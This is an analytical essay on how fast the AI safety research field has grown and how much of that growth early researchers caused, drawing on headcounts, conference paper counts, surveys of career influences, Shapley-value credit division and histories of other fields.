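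The organization has also created a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. Forethought's 2026 comparison similarly considers 2027, 2035 and 2045 separately. 80,000 Hours estimated that BlueDot's courses were responsible for nearly 100 careers, counting careers without discounting the later years of work. None of these methods requires an annual discount rate, but people using them can still disagree about how much an early start is worth.

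A discount rate would help Coefficient Giving with a decision it faces now. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and if the job stays empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year. At the center's 20 percent, delaying $30 million by a year loses $6 million of value, minus whatever the money earns in the meantime. At the 13 percent implied by Soares's trade, the loss is about $4 million.

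## How fast the field has grown

An early researcher's multiplier can be at most roughly as large as the growth in the field's total work, so growth figures are useful even without knowing who caused the growth. No register of AI safety researchers exists, so every figure for the field's size is an estimate. Estimated growth rates range from under 20 to over 50 percent a year, mostly because estimates of how many people worked in the field years ago differ.

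### Two headcounts, three years apart

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed counts. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* he estimated about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

He searched for organizations, partly with an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time safety staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He calls the final numbers "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organizations, three of which had closed by 2025, and the non-technical list has 49.

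McAleese also fitted curves to data on both groups going back to 2010. These give annual growth of 21 percent for technical staff, 24 percent for technical organizations, and about 30 percent for non-technical staff and organizations. The 30 percent is hard to interpret because it comes from a straight-line fit, in which the field adds the same number of people every year and its percentage growth keeps falling.

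The raw counts imply faster growth. Between 2022 and 2025, technical staff grew by 26 percent a year, non-technical staff by 71 percent and the whole field by 40 percent.

The non-technical figure is the least believable. In McAleese's published table, about 290 of the 489 non-technical staff work at organizations that already existed in 2022, when he had counted only 100 people. Either these organizations nearly tripled in three years or his 2022 list left many people out. At least some of the increase comes from looser counting. He counted 5 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022 and 25 in 2025, but someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned transformative AI, which would make the 2025 figure about 6.

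### One list, two histories

The fitted rates also depend on how large each organization was in earlier years, which McAleese mostly did not know. In 2025 he assumed that every organization had its current staff from the day it opened. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, although AI Impacts estimated that it had three or four at the end of 2016. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 for that year was too high.

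In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organization starts with one person and adds staff at a steady pace. The two assumptions give quite different growth histories when applied to his 2025 table of technical organizations.

| Year | Technical staff if each organization always had its 2025 size | Technical staff if each organization grew steadily from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51 | 16 |
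| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2023 | 522 | 245 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

From 2022 to 2025, the field grew by 16 percent a year in one history and by 56 percent a year in the other. McAleese's direct count of 300 people in 2022 lies between the two histories' figures for that year. The steady-growth history fits the early years better. It agrees with the commenter's memory of 2015, and its figure of seven MIRI researchers in 2016 matches the number of research fellows MIRI had. Its 2022 figure is probably too low, since it counts only one person at each of 14 organizations that had just opened.

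In both histories, technical staff grew by 22 to 26 percent a year from 2015 to 2020 and by 45 to 50 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. After 2023, one shows growth of 8 percent a year and the other shows 57 percent.

A reader thought the last point on McAleese's graph looked like the start of a plateau. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, so organizations that would open later in 2025 were missing. His method would also make the curve seem to level off at the end even if the field were growing as fast as ever. It assigns all of an organization's growth to its first year, so the 31 people at the evaluator METR all appear in 2023, while organizations that opened in 2024 and 2025 appear with few staff because they have had little time to hire.

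### From a few dozen people in 2017

80,000 Hours gives a much higher rate. It says a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, which it calls growth of 3,000 percent. That is about 54 percent a year.

Starting in 2017 makes growth look faster, because it leaves out most of the slow early period that McAleese's fitted curves include. But the growth rate depends even more on the starting count than on the starting year. If every organization on McAleese's two lists had its 2025 staff from the beginning, about 220 people worked in the field in 2017, and it has grown by 22 percent a year since. If the organizations grew steadily from one person, the field had about 70 people in 2017 and the rate is 41 percent. Starting from "a few dozen" people raises the rate to 54 percent. All three estimates end with about the same number of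 people.

Different definitions could explain some of the remaining difference. McAleese includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which study the social effects of AI in general. Counting such groups in 2025 but only researchers worried about catastrophe in 2017 would exaggerate the growth.

Both estimates leave out a lot of people. An academic who works on technical safety told McAleese that his count covered staff at AI safety organizations, and that many researchers who do safety work neither use the label nor belong to such an organization. McAleese agreed. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were higher in 2025 than in 2022, and guessed that the 2025 count was also 50 to 100 percent too low. McAleese said the estimates had risen because he had listed more organizations and changed his assumption about their early staff.

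An undercount distorts the growth rate only if the missing part of the field grew faster or slower than the part McAleese counted. If he missed half of the field in both 2022 and 2025, the field still grew by 40 percent a year. There is some sign that the missing part grew faster in governance research, since 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. But adding a tag is easy and the subject had become fashionable, so the number of tags may have grown faster than the number of researchers.

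### Safety papers at the main conferences

Academics are easier to find through their papers. Researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model labeled it as AI safety, a neighboring subject such as fairness or reliability, or general work on AI capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields. The researchers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each safety paper.

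| Year | Safety share of accepted papers | Safety papers | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 2.9 times |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 1.5 times |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 2.1 times |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 3.7 times |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 2.0 times |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 1.3 times so far |

The number of safety papers roughly doubled each year on average from 2019 to 2025, far faster than any headcount grew. Between 2019 and 2026 it rose 111-fold, partly because machine learning as a whole grew. The conferences grew 4.4-fold, and the share of their papers that dealt with safety grew 25-fold. The big jump came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled. Since then the share has risen by about two percentage points a year, which is slower growth in proportional terms than before.

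Paper counts only loosely measure how many people work in the field. One researcher can write several papers in a year, and a graduate student who writes one on jailbreaks may never write another on safety. The earliest counts are so small that misclassifying a handful of papers would change the growth rate. The team says that the boundary between safety and related areas is fuzzy and that it did not score how much each paper bears on existential risk. The conference counts also miss a lot of safety work that appears as workshop papers, reports or blog posts.

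The subfields have grown unevenly. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about training methods for alignment. Only 27 are about agent foundations, the abstract theory of how rational agents behave, which was MIRI's speciality. McAleese's table lists 8 people in agent foundations in 2025, after MIRI stopped that work, compared with 10 at MIRI alone before. Someone who thinks agent foundations was the most important kind of research could reasonably say that the field has not grown.

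The same team searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could get had one. The number of connected papers rose 30-fold, while the number of other papers rose from 4 to about 800. The team estimates that its search missed about a tenth of the connections, too few to change this pattern. Most of the growth in papers has come from researchers with no visible tie to the organizations on McAleese's lists, though some of them may have taken up the subject because of work done at those organizations.

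### Laboratories, institutes and training places in 2026

No one seems to have repeated the full count in 2026, but newer figures exist for parts of the field, and several are much higher than McAleese's. The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI risks, reports more than 100 technical staff, compared with the 50 McAleese listed.

The difference is larger at the companies. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese's lists have 105 people at the same companies, 25 of them at OpenAI.

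Both counts could be right, because they cover different jobs. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, also gave a figure of about 200 in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* reports that he was describing several teams, including the alignment team and people who build product guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. McAleese counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from what they publish.

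These choices can easily be mistaken for growth. Adding Olson's figure and the institute's to McAleese's lists would raise the 2025 total from about 1,100 to about 1,400. Growth since 2022, when the count was 400, would then be about 53 percent a year instead of 40. But the 2022 count left out the same sort of company staff, so most of the extra 13 points would come from the change of definition.

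The number of safety researchers at a company can also fall. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, resignations had decimated the company's researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (Fortune, 2024). Those who left that year included co-founder John Schulman and both heads of the team working on superintelligence. Such departures reduce the field's headcount by less than the company's, because researchers who move to another company are still in the field. Google DeepMind's main safety teams, meanwhile, grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent in the first part of 2024. One of their leaders said the teams could reasonably be counted as anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary.

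That boundary is getting harder to draw. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under one vice president in July 2026, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind now focuses more on getting its methods into production. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of the companies' published research that concerns safety, rather than counting staff. It finds that OpenAI's share is rising, but the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and it uses an index of papers for DeepMind but blog posts for the other companies.

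Researchers in the field disagree about who counts as working directly on alignment. In June 2026 a forum post titled *PSA* argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It listed only the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One reply counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work, because it included those who study and improve the alignment of current models. Neither side disputed that most of the field does other work, such as evaluations, control or policy.

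The number of training places has grown quickly. GovAI, which researches AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organizations that 80,000 Hours consulted, expected programmes across the field to train about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 others in 2026. That is twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field. But if a typical place lasts three months, the trainees would do about 575 researcher-years of work, and the field will keep only those who find a job or a grant afterwards.

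Many trainees may not become working researchers. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organizations have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Even with money available, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, so employers hire people who need little supervision. This fits Kidd's observation that applications to MATS grow much faster than the number of working researchers. A count of trainees would therefore overstate how fast the field is growing.

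### Where the curve is heading

A shortage of mentors slows a field's growth but doesn't limit its final size. If every senior researcher can train one newcomer a year, and newcomers eventually become senior, the field still grows exponentially, but more slowly than the number of applicants would allow. AI could limit the field's size, because the organizations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

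The evidence up to 2025 therefore suggests that the field grew slowly until about 2020, accelerated sharply until 2023, and has grown fast since then, though nobody has measured the recent rate well. I don't think the evidence shows a plateau.

 The rise in conference papers and the new figures from the British institute point the same way for 2026.

AI safety is adding staff but may not be catching up with the rest of the AI industry. 80,000 Hours says that the industry is growing faster than AI safety in both money and staff. One commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, and noted that OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

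Ord's hundredfold estimate from 2014 requires the field to grow by 14 to 20 percent a year for decades. Growth has been faster than that so far. The number of technical staff rose by 24 percent a year from 2014 to 2025 if organizations were always their 2025 size, and by 35 percent a year if they grew steadily.

But only 11 years have passed. In the history with steady growth, technical researchers had done about 115 researcher-years by the end of 2014 and about 1,900 by the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. In the other history, the increase is about 8-fold. These increases are the upper limits on the multiplier for a researcher-year in 2014. With a feedback exponent of 0.5, the multiplier would be 3 to 4.

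At 26 percent a year, the 17-fold increase would grow to about 31-fold by the end of 2027 and reach a hundredfold in 2032. Ord's figure is therefore not possible if transformative AI arrives in the next year or two. If it arrives later, the figure is possible, but only if the early members caused nearly all of the growth.

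## How much of the growth early members caused

Total work in technical AI safety grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2014 and the end of 2025, if organizations grew steadily. A researcher-year in 2014 could therefore have a multiplier anywhere from 1 to 17, depending on the feedback exponent, *e*. No one has measured *e*. Estimating it requires separating the growth that existing researchers caused from the growth that would have happened anyway.

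### Inside and outside causes

Members make the field grow when they recruit, train or hire newcomers. Adam Kaufman, for example, went from a Harvard reading group to Redwood Research. The biggest outside cause of growth is visible progress in AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people who had never read anything about AI safety soon had a reason to think about it. Companies selling chatbots needed staff to keep the chatbots from misbehaving, and the British government set up an institute to test advanced models.

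Many careers have both kinds of cause. According to Bergal, Kaufman also became more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept improving. Hiring by companies and governments can have both kinds of cause too. A company may need a safety team to sell its product, while people who had argued for such a team for years supply the idea and some of its first members.

The timing of growth is one way to distinguish recruitment by members from outside shocks. If members bring in most newcomers, each year's intake depends on how many members there already are, and growth is fairly smooth. An outside shock produces a jump in many places at once, including places with no members. Technical staff grew by 22 to 26 percent a year from 2015 to 2020 and by 45 to 50 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. If members caused all of the earlier growth and kept recruiting at the same rate, they caused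 a little over half of the later growth.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Deep learning was already attracting people before 2020, so members probably did not cause all of the earlier growth. But a boom can make members better recruiters, because more of the people they meet already care about AI. ChatGPT came out near the end of the fast period, so it can't explain all of the acceleration.

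Newcomers with no tie to earlier members are a second kind of evidence. The share of conference safety papers with a visible tie to the field's organizations fell from more than half in 2019 to 16 percent in 2026. This suggests that outside causes now dominate in academia, though this measure would miss an author inspired by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bergal has noticed a similar change. Many more of the people doing valuable work came through effective altruism before 2023, and newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

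### What people in the field say influenced them

Coefficient Giving has twice asked people in and around the field how they got there. In late 2020 it invited 242 people to take a long survey, and 217 did. According to Eli Rose's report on the survey, the invitations went mostly to people whom the funder or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. The invitees worked on, or were interested in, several problems that matter for the long-term future, including AI.

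Respondents brainstormed anything that had increased their expected positive impact on the world since they were teenagers, then picked the four most important factors, which could include a parent or natural curiosity. About 45 to 50 percent of these factors were clearly linked to effective altruism or neighboring communities.

The answers pointed to a much flatter distribution of influence than the one Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel had thought plausible, in which a few community-building efforts did more than 100 times as much as the rest. When they counted only the largest influences, organizations got about 40 percent of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30 percent, books and other writing 15 percent, and groups 10 percent. Some individuals had as much influence through conversations and introductions as whole organizations did. An early member could therefore matter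 a great deal, but no small set of early members accounts for most of the careers.

The 2023 survey again asked for the top four influences without offering a list. It covered people working on, or likely to work on, global catastrophic risks, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations. Of the 329 respondents, 60 percent named at least one programme or organization the funder was supporting. The table gives some of the most common answers and a few less common ones.

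| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Bergal, whose team ran the survey, lists several reasons for caution. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought funded programmes to mind. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence of what works now.

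The 2020 results suggest that answers depend heavily on how a question is asked. The funder ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted. Rose advised mostly ignoring the high rank. The free listing used for the 60 percent figure is therefore the better method, though it doesn't remove the bias in who took part.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was much larger and open to anyone in effective altruism, gave similar results. Respondents most often credited personal contact with other members, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. This makes it less likely that the funder's choice of respondents produced the whole pattern. But both surveys reached people who had stayed, so they provide little evidence about people whom the community put off or who came to AI safety without encountering it.

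In their most common answers, respondents also credited capacity-building more than early AI safety research. Yudkowsky's writing, Bostrom's writing and the Future of Humanity Institute, the items closest to the researchers of 2012, appear 58 times, so at most 18 percent of respondents named any of them. Early researchers may have influenced many of the other respondents through the university groups and 80,000 Hours, but those organizations grew out of effective altruism, which had other causes and other founders.

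### Would they have come anyway?

People who name an influence might have entered the field without it. The 2020 survey asked respondents what had set them apart from people of similar ability and background. A student who would have worked on AI safety anyway also differs from most classmates, and could truthfully name a group that helped.

Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that having people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. For someone who started work at the beginning of 2022, six months is about 8 percent of the six years they would have worked by the end of 2027. Brewer added that her early interest led her to a summer fellowship, so the effect may be larger than six months.

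Her colleague Julian Hazell credits a grant and a fellowship with making him useful much faster, but thinks he "probably would've eventually found" his way into the field without them. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had by contrast expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could explore AI safety without being sure of it. Without such influences he might well have gone into finance, in which case most of the credit for his safety work belongs to the people who diverted him.

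These accounts are hand-picked too, and even an honest respondent has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Following up applicants a programme narrowly rejected would give a better answer. If most of them are working on AI safety three years later, the programme mainly helped people enter the field sooner. MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants, so it has many such people to follow.

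Comparing similar universities could also help estimate how much growth the groups caused. In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that respondents credited to all groups, while Rose saw room for far more at Princeton and MIT. If the groups only gathered students who were already interested because of the news, strong universities without an active group should have sent about as many people into the field. The survey can't settle this because it measured only how much credit respondents gave to groups, and some groups were older than others.

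### Dividing the credit

As the Apollo Research example showed, several parties can each truthfully claim credit for the same people. If a recruit needed a student group, a grant and a training programme, and would not have joined without all three, crediting each with one recruit gives a total of three when only one person joined.

When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 59 percent said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans. If everyone surveyed also credited 80,000 Hours, and each organization counted everyone it had influenced, the two would together claim 159 careers for every 100 people. When asked which had influenced them most, 61 percent chose 80,000 Hours and 7 percent chose the Centre.

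Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends dividing the credit with a formula from cooperative game theory. Each party's credit is the average amount by which the total rises when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. The three programmes can join in six orders, and the recruit is gained only when the last one joins. Each programme is last in two of the six orders, so each gets credit for a third of a recruit.

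Shapley values also work when counterfactual impacts add up to less than the total impact. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently. If only one of them had been missing, the world would still have had calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half. The same applies to two programmes that would each have reached the same student without the other.

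In Sempere's hiring example, one organization has one job and several idle, equally good applicants. No single applicant makes a difference, since another would take the job. With three applicants, the organization gets 75 percent of the credit and each applicant gets about 8 percent. With only one applicant, the two split the credit equally. If a shortage of jobs limits the field, this supports giving founders more credit than the people they hire.

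If the people who joined in the boom after 2022 needed both the fame of chatbots and a community able to train them, the method gives the fame and the community half the credit each. But the result depends on how the parties are grouped. If the community instead counts as 50 early members, each of them necessary, the chatbots' share falls from a half to 1/51. Sempere finds the same problem in his example of a vaccination campaign. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten.

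Shapley values can also mislead someone who is deciding what to do next. Suppose a programme can recruit either three people whom another programme will certainly recruit if it doesn't, or one person whom nobody else will reach. The Shapley value of the first choice is 1.5 recruits and that of the second is 1, yet only the second adds anyone to the field. Sempere makes a case for using Shapley values when people plan together. Twenty people who each maximize their counterfactual impact would all join a project worth 100 that needs every one of them, although they could produce 200 by each doing a separate project worth 10. The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls Shapley values "indisputably correct" for cooperation, which seems too strong given how much they depend on how contributors are grouped.

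The field-growth multiplier is a counterfactual quantity, so it is the right one for judging whether bringing five people into the field in 2012 was worthwhile. Adding up many people's multipliers requires more care. In the earlier example of a field that has done 50 researcher-years and will do 1,000, each of the first 50 researcher-years has a multiplier of 20 if *e* is 1. Adding these multipliers credits the first 50 with all 1,000, including the work of everyone who came because of ChatGPT. If *e* is 0.5, each has a multiplier of 4.5, and the total is about 220.

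An early member's share of the credit also shrinks with each generation of recruits. Suppose each person recruits two others, but half of each generation would have joined anyway and recruited the same people. An early member's chain contains 2 people in the first generation, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. The early member caused half of the first generation to join, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third, which is one person in each generation, or 3 of the 14 in total.

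### Ideas that spread like diseases

Since the 1960s, researchers have used epidemic models to study how scientific fields grow. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews the Goffman–Newill model, in which a scientist who catches an idea writes a paper on it, and others catch the idea from the paper. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues) uses such models to describe how Feynman diagrams, a way of drawing particle interactions, spread among physicists.

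Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, then fitted one model to six fields. It sorts scientists into those who might take up an idea, those in training, those publishing on it, and those who have stopped. People start training at a rate that depends on contact:

new trainees per year = *β* × *S* × *I* / *N*

Here *S* is the number of people who might take up the idea, *I* is the number already publishing, *N* is the total population and *β* is the strength of contact. The pool of potential researchers can also grow, either by a constant number each year or in proportion to the population. The reproductive number *R*₀ is how many people an average adopter brings in while plenty of potential recruits remain.

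| Field | *R*₀ | How the pool of potential researchers grew | Event outside or early in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | in proportion to the population | later measurements favoured the theory |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | about 160 a year | the same measurements counted against it |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | about 470 a year | public alarm over mad cow disease |
| H5N1 bird flu | 2.4 | about 140 a year | first human cases, in 1997, and later outbreaks |
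| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | in proportion to the population | new production method in 1991 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | in proportion to the population, from 1990 | algorithms by Shor and Grover in the mid-1990s |

The model assumes that members cause growth, since nobody can begin training without contact with someone already publishing, so an *R*₀ above 1 in every field is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The *R*₀ of 64 for inflation may mean little. The number of authors in that field rose in almost a straight line for over 20 years, and Bettencourt and colleagues explain that the fit depends mainly on growth in the pool of potential recruits and much less on the strength of contact. They write that distinguishing a growing pool from more effective persuasion would take more data, such as records of PhD theses.

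In three of the six fields, the model fitted best with a constant yearly supply of potential researchers, regardless of the field's size. For quantum computing, it fitted best when the supply began in 1990, after two decades in which very few people worked on the subject. AI safety after 2022 may be similar, with a small group already publishing when a much larger pool of potential researchers appeared. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people already in a field enlarge the pool. That extension would come closest to measuring a feedback exponent.

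### How other fields grew

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Coefficient Giving, concluded that fields "vary hugely" in how much of their growth comes from deliberate movement-building rather than outside conditions.

Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the John A. Hartford Foundation, which had put $451 million into 560 grants for training, research centers and curricula by 2012. By contrast, he thinks that no small group's strategy explains the surge in environmentalism, although foundations gave early money to nearly every new organization. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to air and water pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and by 1975 its twelve leading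 organizations employed 40.

Bioethics, the study of moral problems in medicine, falls between these two and resembles AI safety most. New technology such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment created demand for ethical advice, and a small group of theologians and philosophers was ready to give it. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from early funders probably played a major role. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says it is hard to know.

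Europe offers a rough comparison. It had the same medical advances, but its medical societies kept control of ethical questions, and bioethicists there had much less authority. The advances alone did not produce an influential new field. American bioethicists succeeded partly because doctors had left ethical questions open to outsiders, which the field's founders did not cause.

One person can matter a great deal in such conditions. Henry Manne set up seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of American federal judges had attended one. He also organized a fellowship programme that put economists through law school, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts. Economists at Chicago had started the field before Manne set up his seminars, so his multiplier depended on theirs.

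Early members can also hold a field back. Advocates of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology sought publicity before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Both fields may instead have stalled because their central claims were doubtful, so Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered. If it did matter, extra early work of this kind had a multiplier below 1.

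Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety as it looked in 2016, and most are fields that somebody tried to build and that then grew. He describes his investigations, except the one on bioethics, as quick and impressionistic. The cases therefore can't give an average *e*, but they make values close to 0 or 1 unlikely for a field that had both a prepared group and a large outside shock.

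### A range for the feedback exponent

The evidence is better for separate periods than for the whole history. For 2015 to 2020, it seems reasonable to put the share of growth that early members caused between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower figure is slightly below the share of influences that respondents to the 2020 survey tied to the community, mostly from 2015 to 2018. The higher figure leaves only a fifth of the growth to progress in deep learning and other outside causes.

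If members kept recruiting at the same rate after 2020 while the field's growth sped up, the exponent fell to between about 0.2 and 0.45. If the conference papers with visible ties are representative, it is about 0.16.

Total technical work grew 17-fold, rising about 3.5-fold by the end of 2020 and 4.8-fold after that. Combining the lowest figures gives a researcher-year in 2014 a multiplier of about 2, and combining the highest gives a little over 5. Raising the 17-fold growth to a constant exponent of roughly 0.25 to 0.6 would give the same multipliers.

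These limits are judgments, and a good study of rejected applicants could change them. They apply to an average year of work in the field. Respondents most often named university groups and 80,000 Hours, where many of the recruiters were not AI safety researchers, so a year spent only on research probably belongs in the lower half of the range. A year spent building the student group at Oxford or Harvard may have had a multiplier well above the range.

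## What early researchers trained and founded

If a researcher-year in 2014 led to between one and four later ones, it should be possible to name some of the people who did the later work. Training programmes have the best records, because their participants can usually say who taught them and where they went next.

### From one mentor to the next

One chain of mentorship starts at MIRI, which together with the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all AI safety work in 2014. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI in 2022, when he was also mentoring for MATS. Four of the former participants whose biographies MATS publishes had him as a mentor. Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. Johannes Treutlein and Nina Panickssery went to Anthropic. Hobbhahn now mentors at MATS, and Panickssery has since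 mentored several groups there and at SPAR, a remote mentoring programme.

Another participant, Thomas Larsen, had Nate Soares as a mentor in early 2023. Larsen continued that work at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now does research at the AI Futures Project. He also helps choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Hobbhahn's first safety research. Larsen thinks he learned more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have alone.

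Some links in these chains are stronger than others. Nobody disputes who supervised whom. The claim that MATS helped Apollo get started rests on Hobbhahn's own judgement, but he gives a specific reason. Founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let future colleagues watch each other's research without committing to anything. The link from MIRI's founders to Hubinger's trainees is much weaker, since it consists mainly of MIRI having employed Hubinger.

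Neel Nanda's chain of mentorship runs through companies instead. He did three internships after leaving Cambridge, and told Bergal that the research in the first, at the Future of Humanity Institute, was more or less useless. Anthropic then hired him to work with Chris Olah, whom he calls a fantastic mentor, and after that he was unlikely to leave the field. Nanda later mentored Joseph Bloom at MATS. Bloom now heads the model transparency team at Britain's AI Security Institute and has mentored researchers at LASR, another training programme. Olah, Nanda and Bloom are three generations of mentors in a field that barely existed when Olah entered it.

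In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd credits Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding MATS. They recruited about five people for the pilot from the first run of the course that BlueDot Impact now offers, including Kidd, who joined the organizers straight afterwards. Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, Warlop left soon after, and Kidd and Christian Smith took over. Kidd describes his own contribution as scaling the programme, which he says has doubled in size every year.

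MATS had trained more than 527 people by mid-2026. If Kidd's arrival made the programme even a tenth larger than it would otherwise have been, about 50 of them were trained because he had a place on a five-person pilot. He also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, in 2023. Other former MATS staff have relaunched a fellowship at Constellation and now manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on safety.

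These chains can involve a lot of chance. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes how Max Nadeau, then a Harvard student, met Tao Lin in 2022 at a small workshop that Nadeau calls "extremely random". Lin offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau expected to be in California for three days and stayed for six weeks. The job became an internship, during which he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who offered him a post at Coefficient Giving when he graduated. He now helps decide which technical research it funds.

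Gabriel Wu attended REMIX, Redwood's interpretability bootcamp, and then interned there. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team, the student group through which Adam Kaufman reached Redwood. Wu now works on alignment at OpenAI. Neither man mentions the other in his account, so the connection between their paths may be a coincidence.

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, seven of the 329 respondents named one of Redwood's bootcamps among their four most important influences, and six named MATS. Chains like Nadeau's exist, but people picked these examples because they turned out well.

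### What happened to whole groups

Figures for whole programmes are less selective but have other problems. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023), and 72 of them, or 46 percent, responded. Of the respondents, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

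That is about 56 people in total. The true share would be 36 percent if none of the roughly 85 people who didn't answer were in the field, and 90 percent if all of them were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer its surveys, so the true share seems more likely to be below 78 percent than above it.

The independent researchers also varied a lot. Some had a steady grant and a clear project. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that the work would make a difference. Of all respondents, 68 percent had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post.

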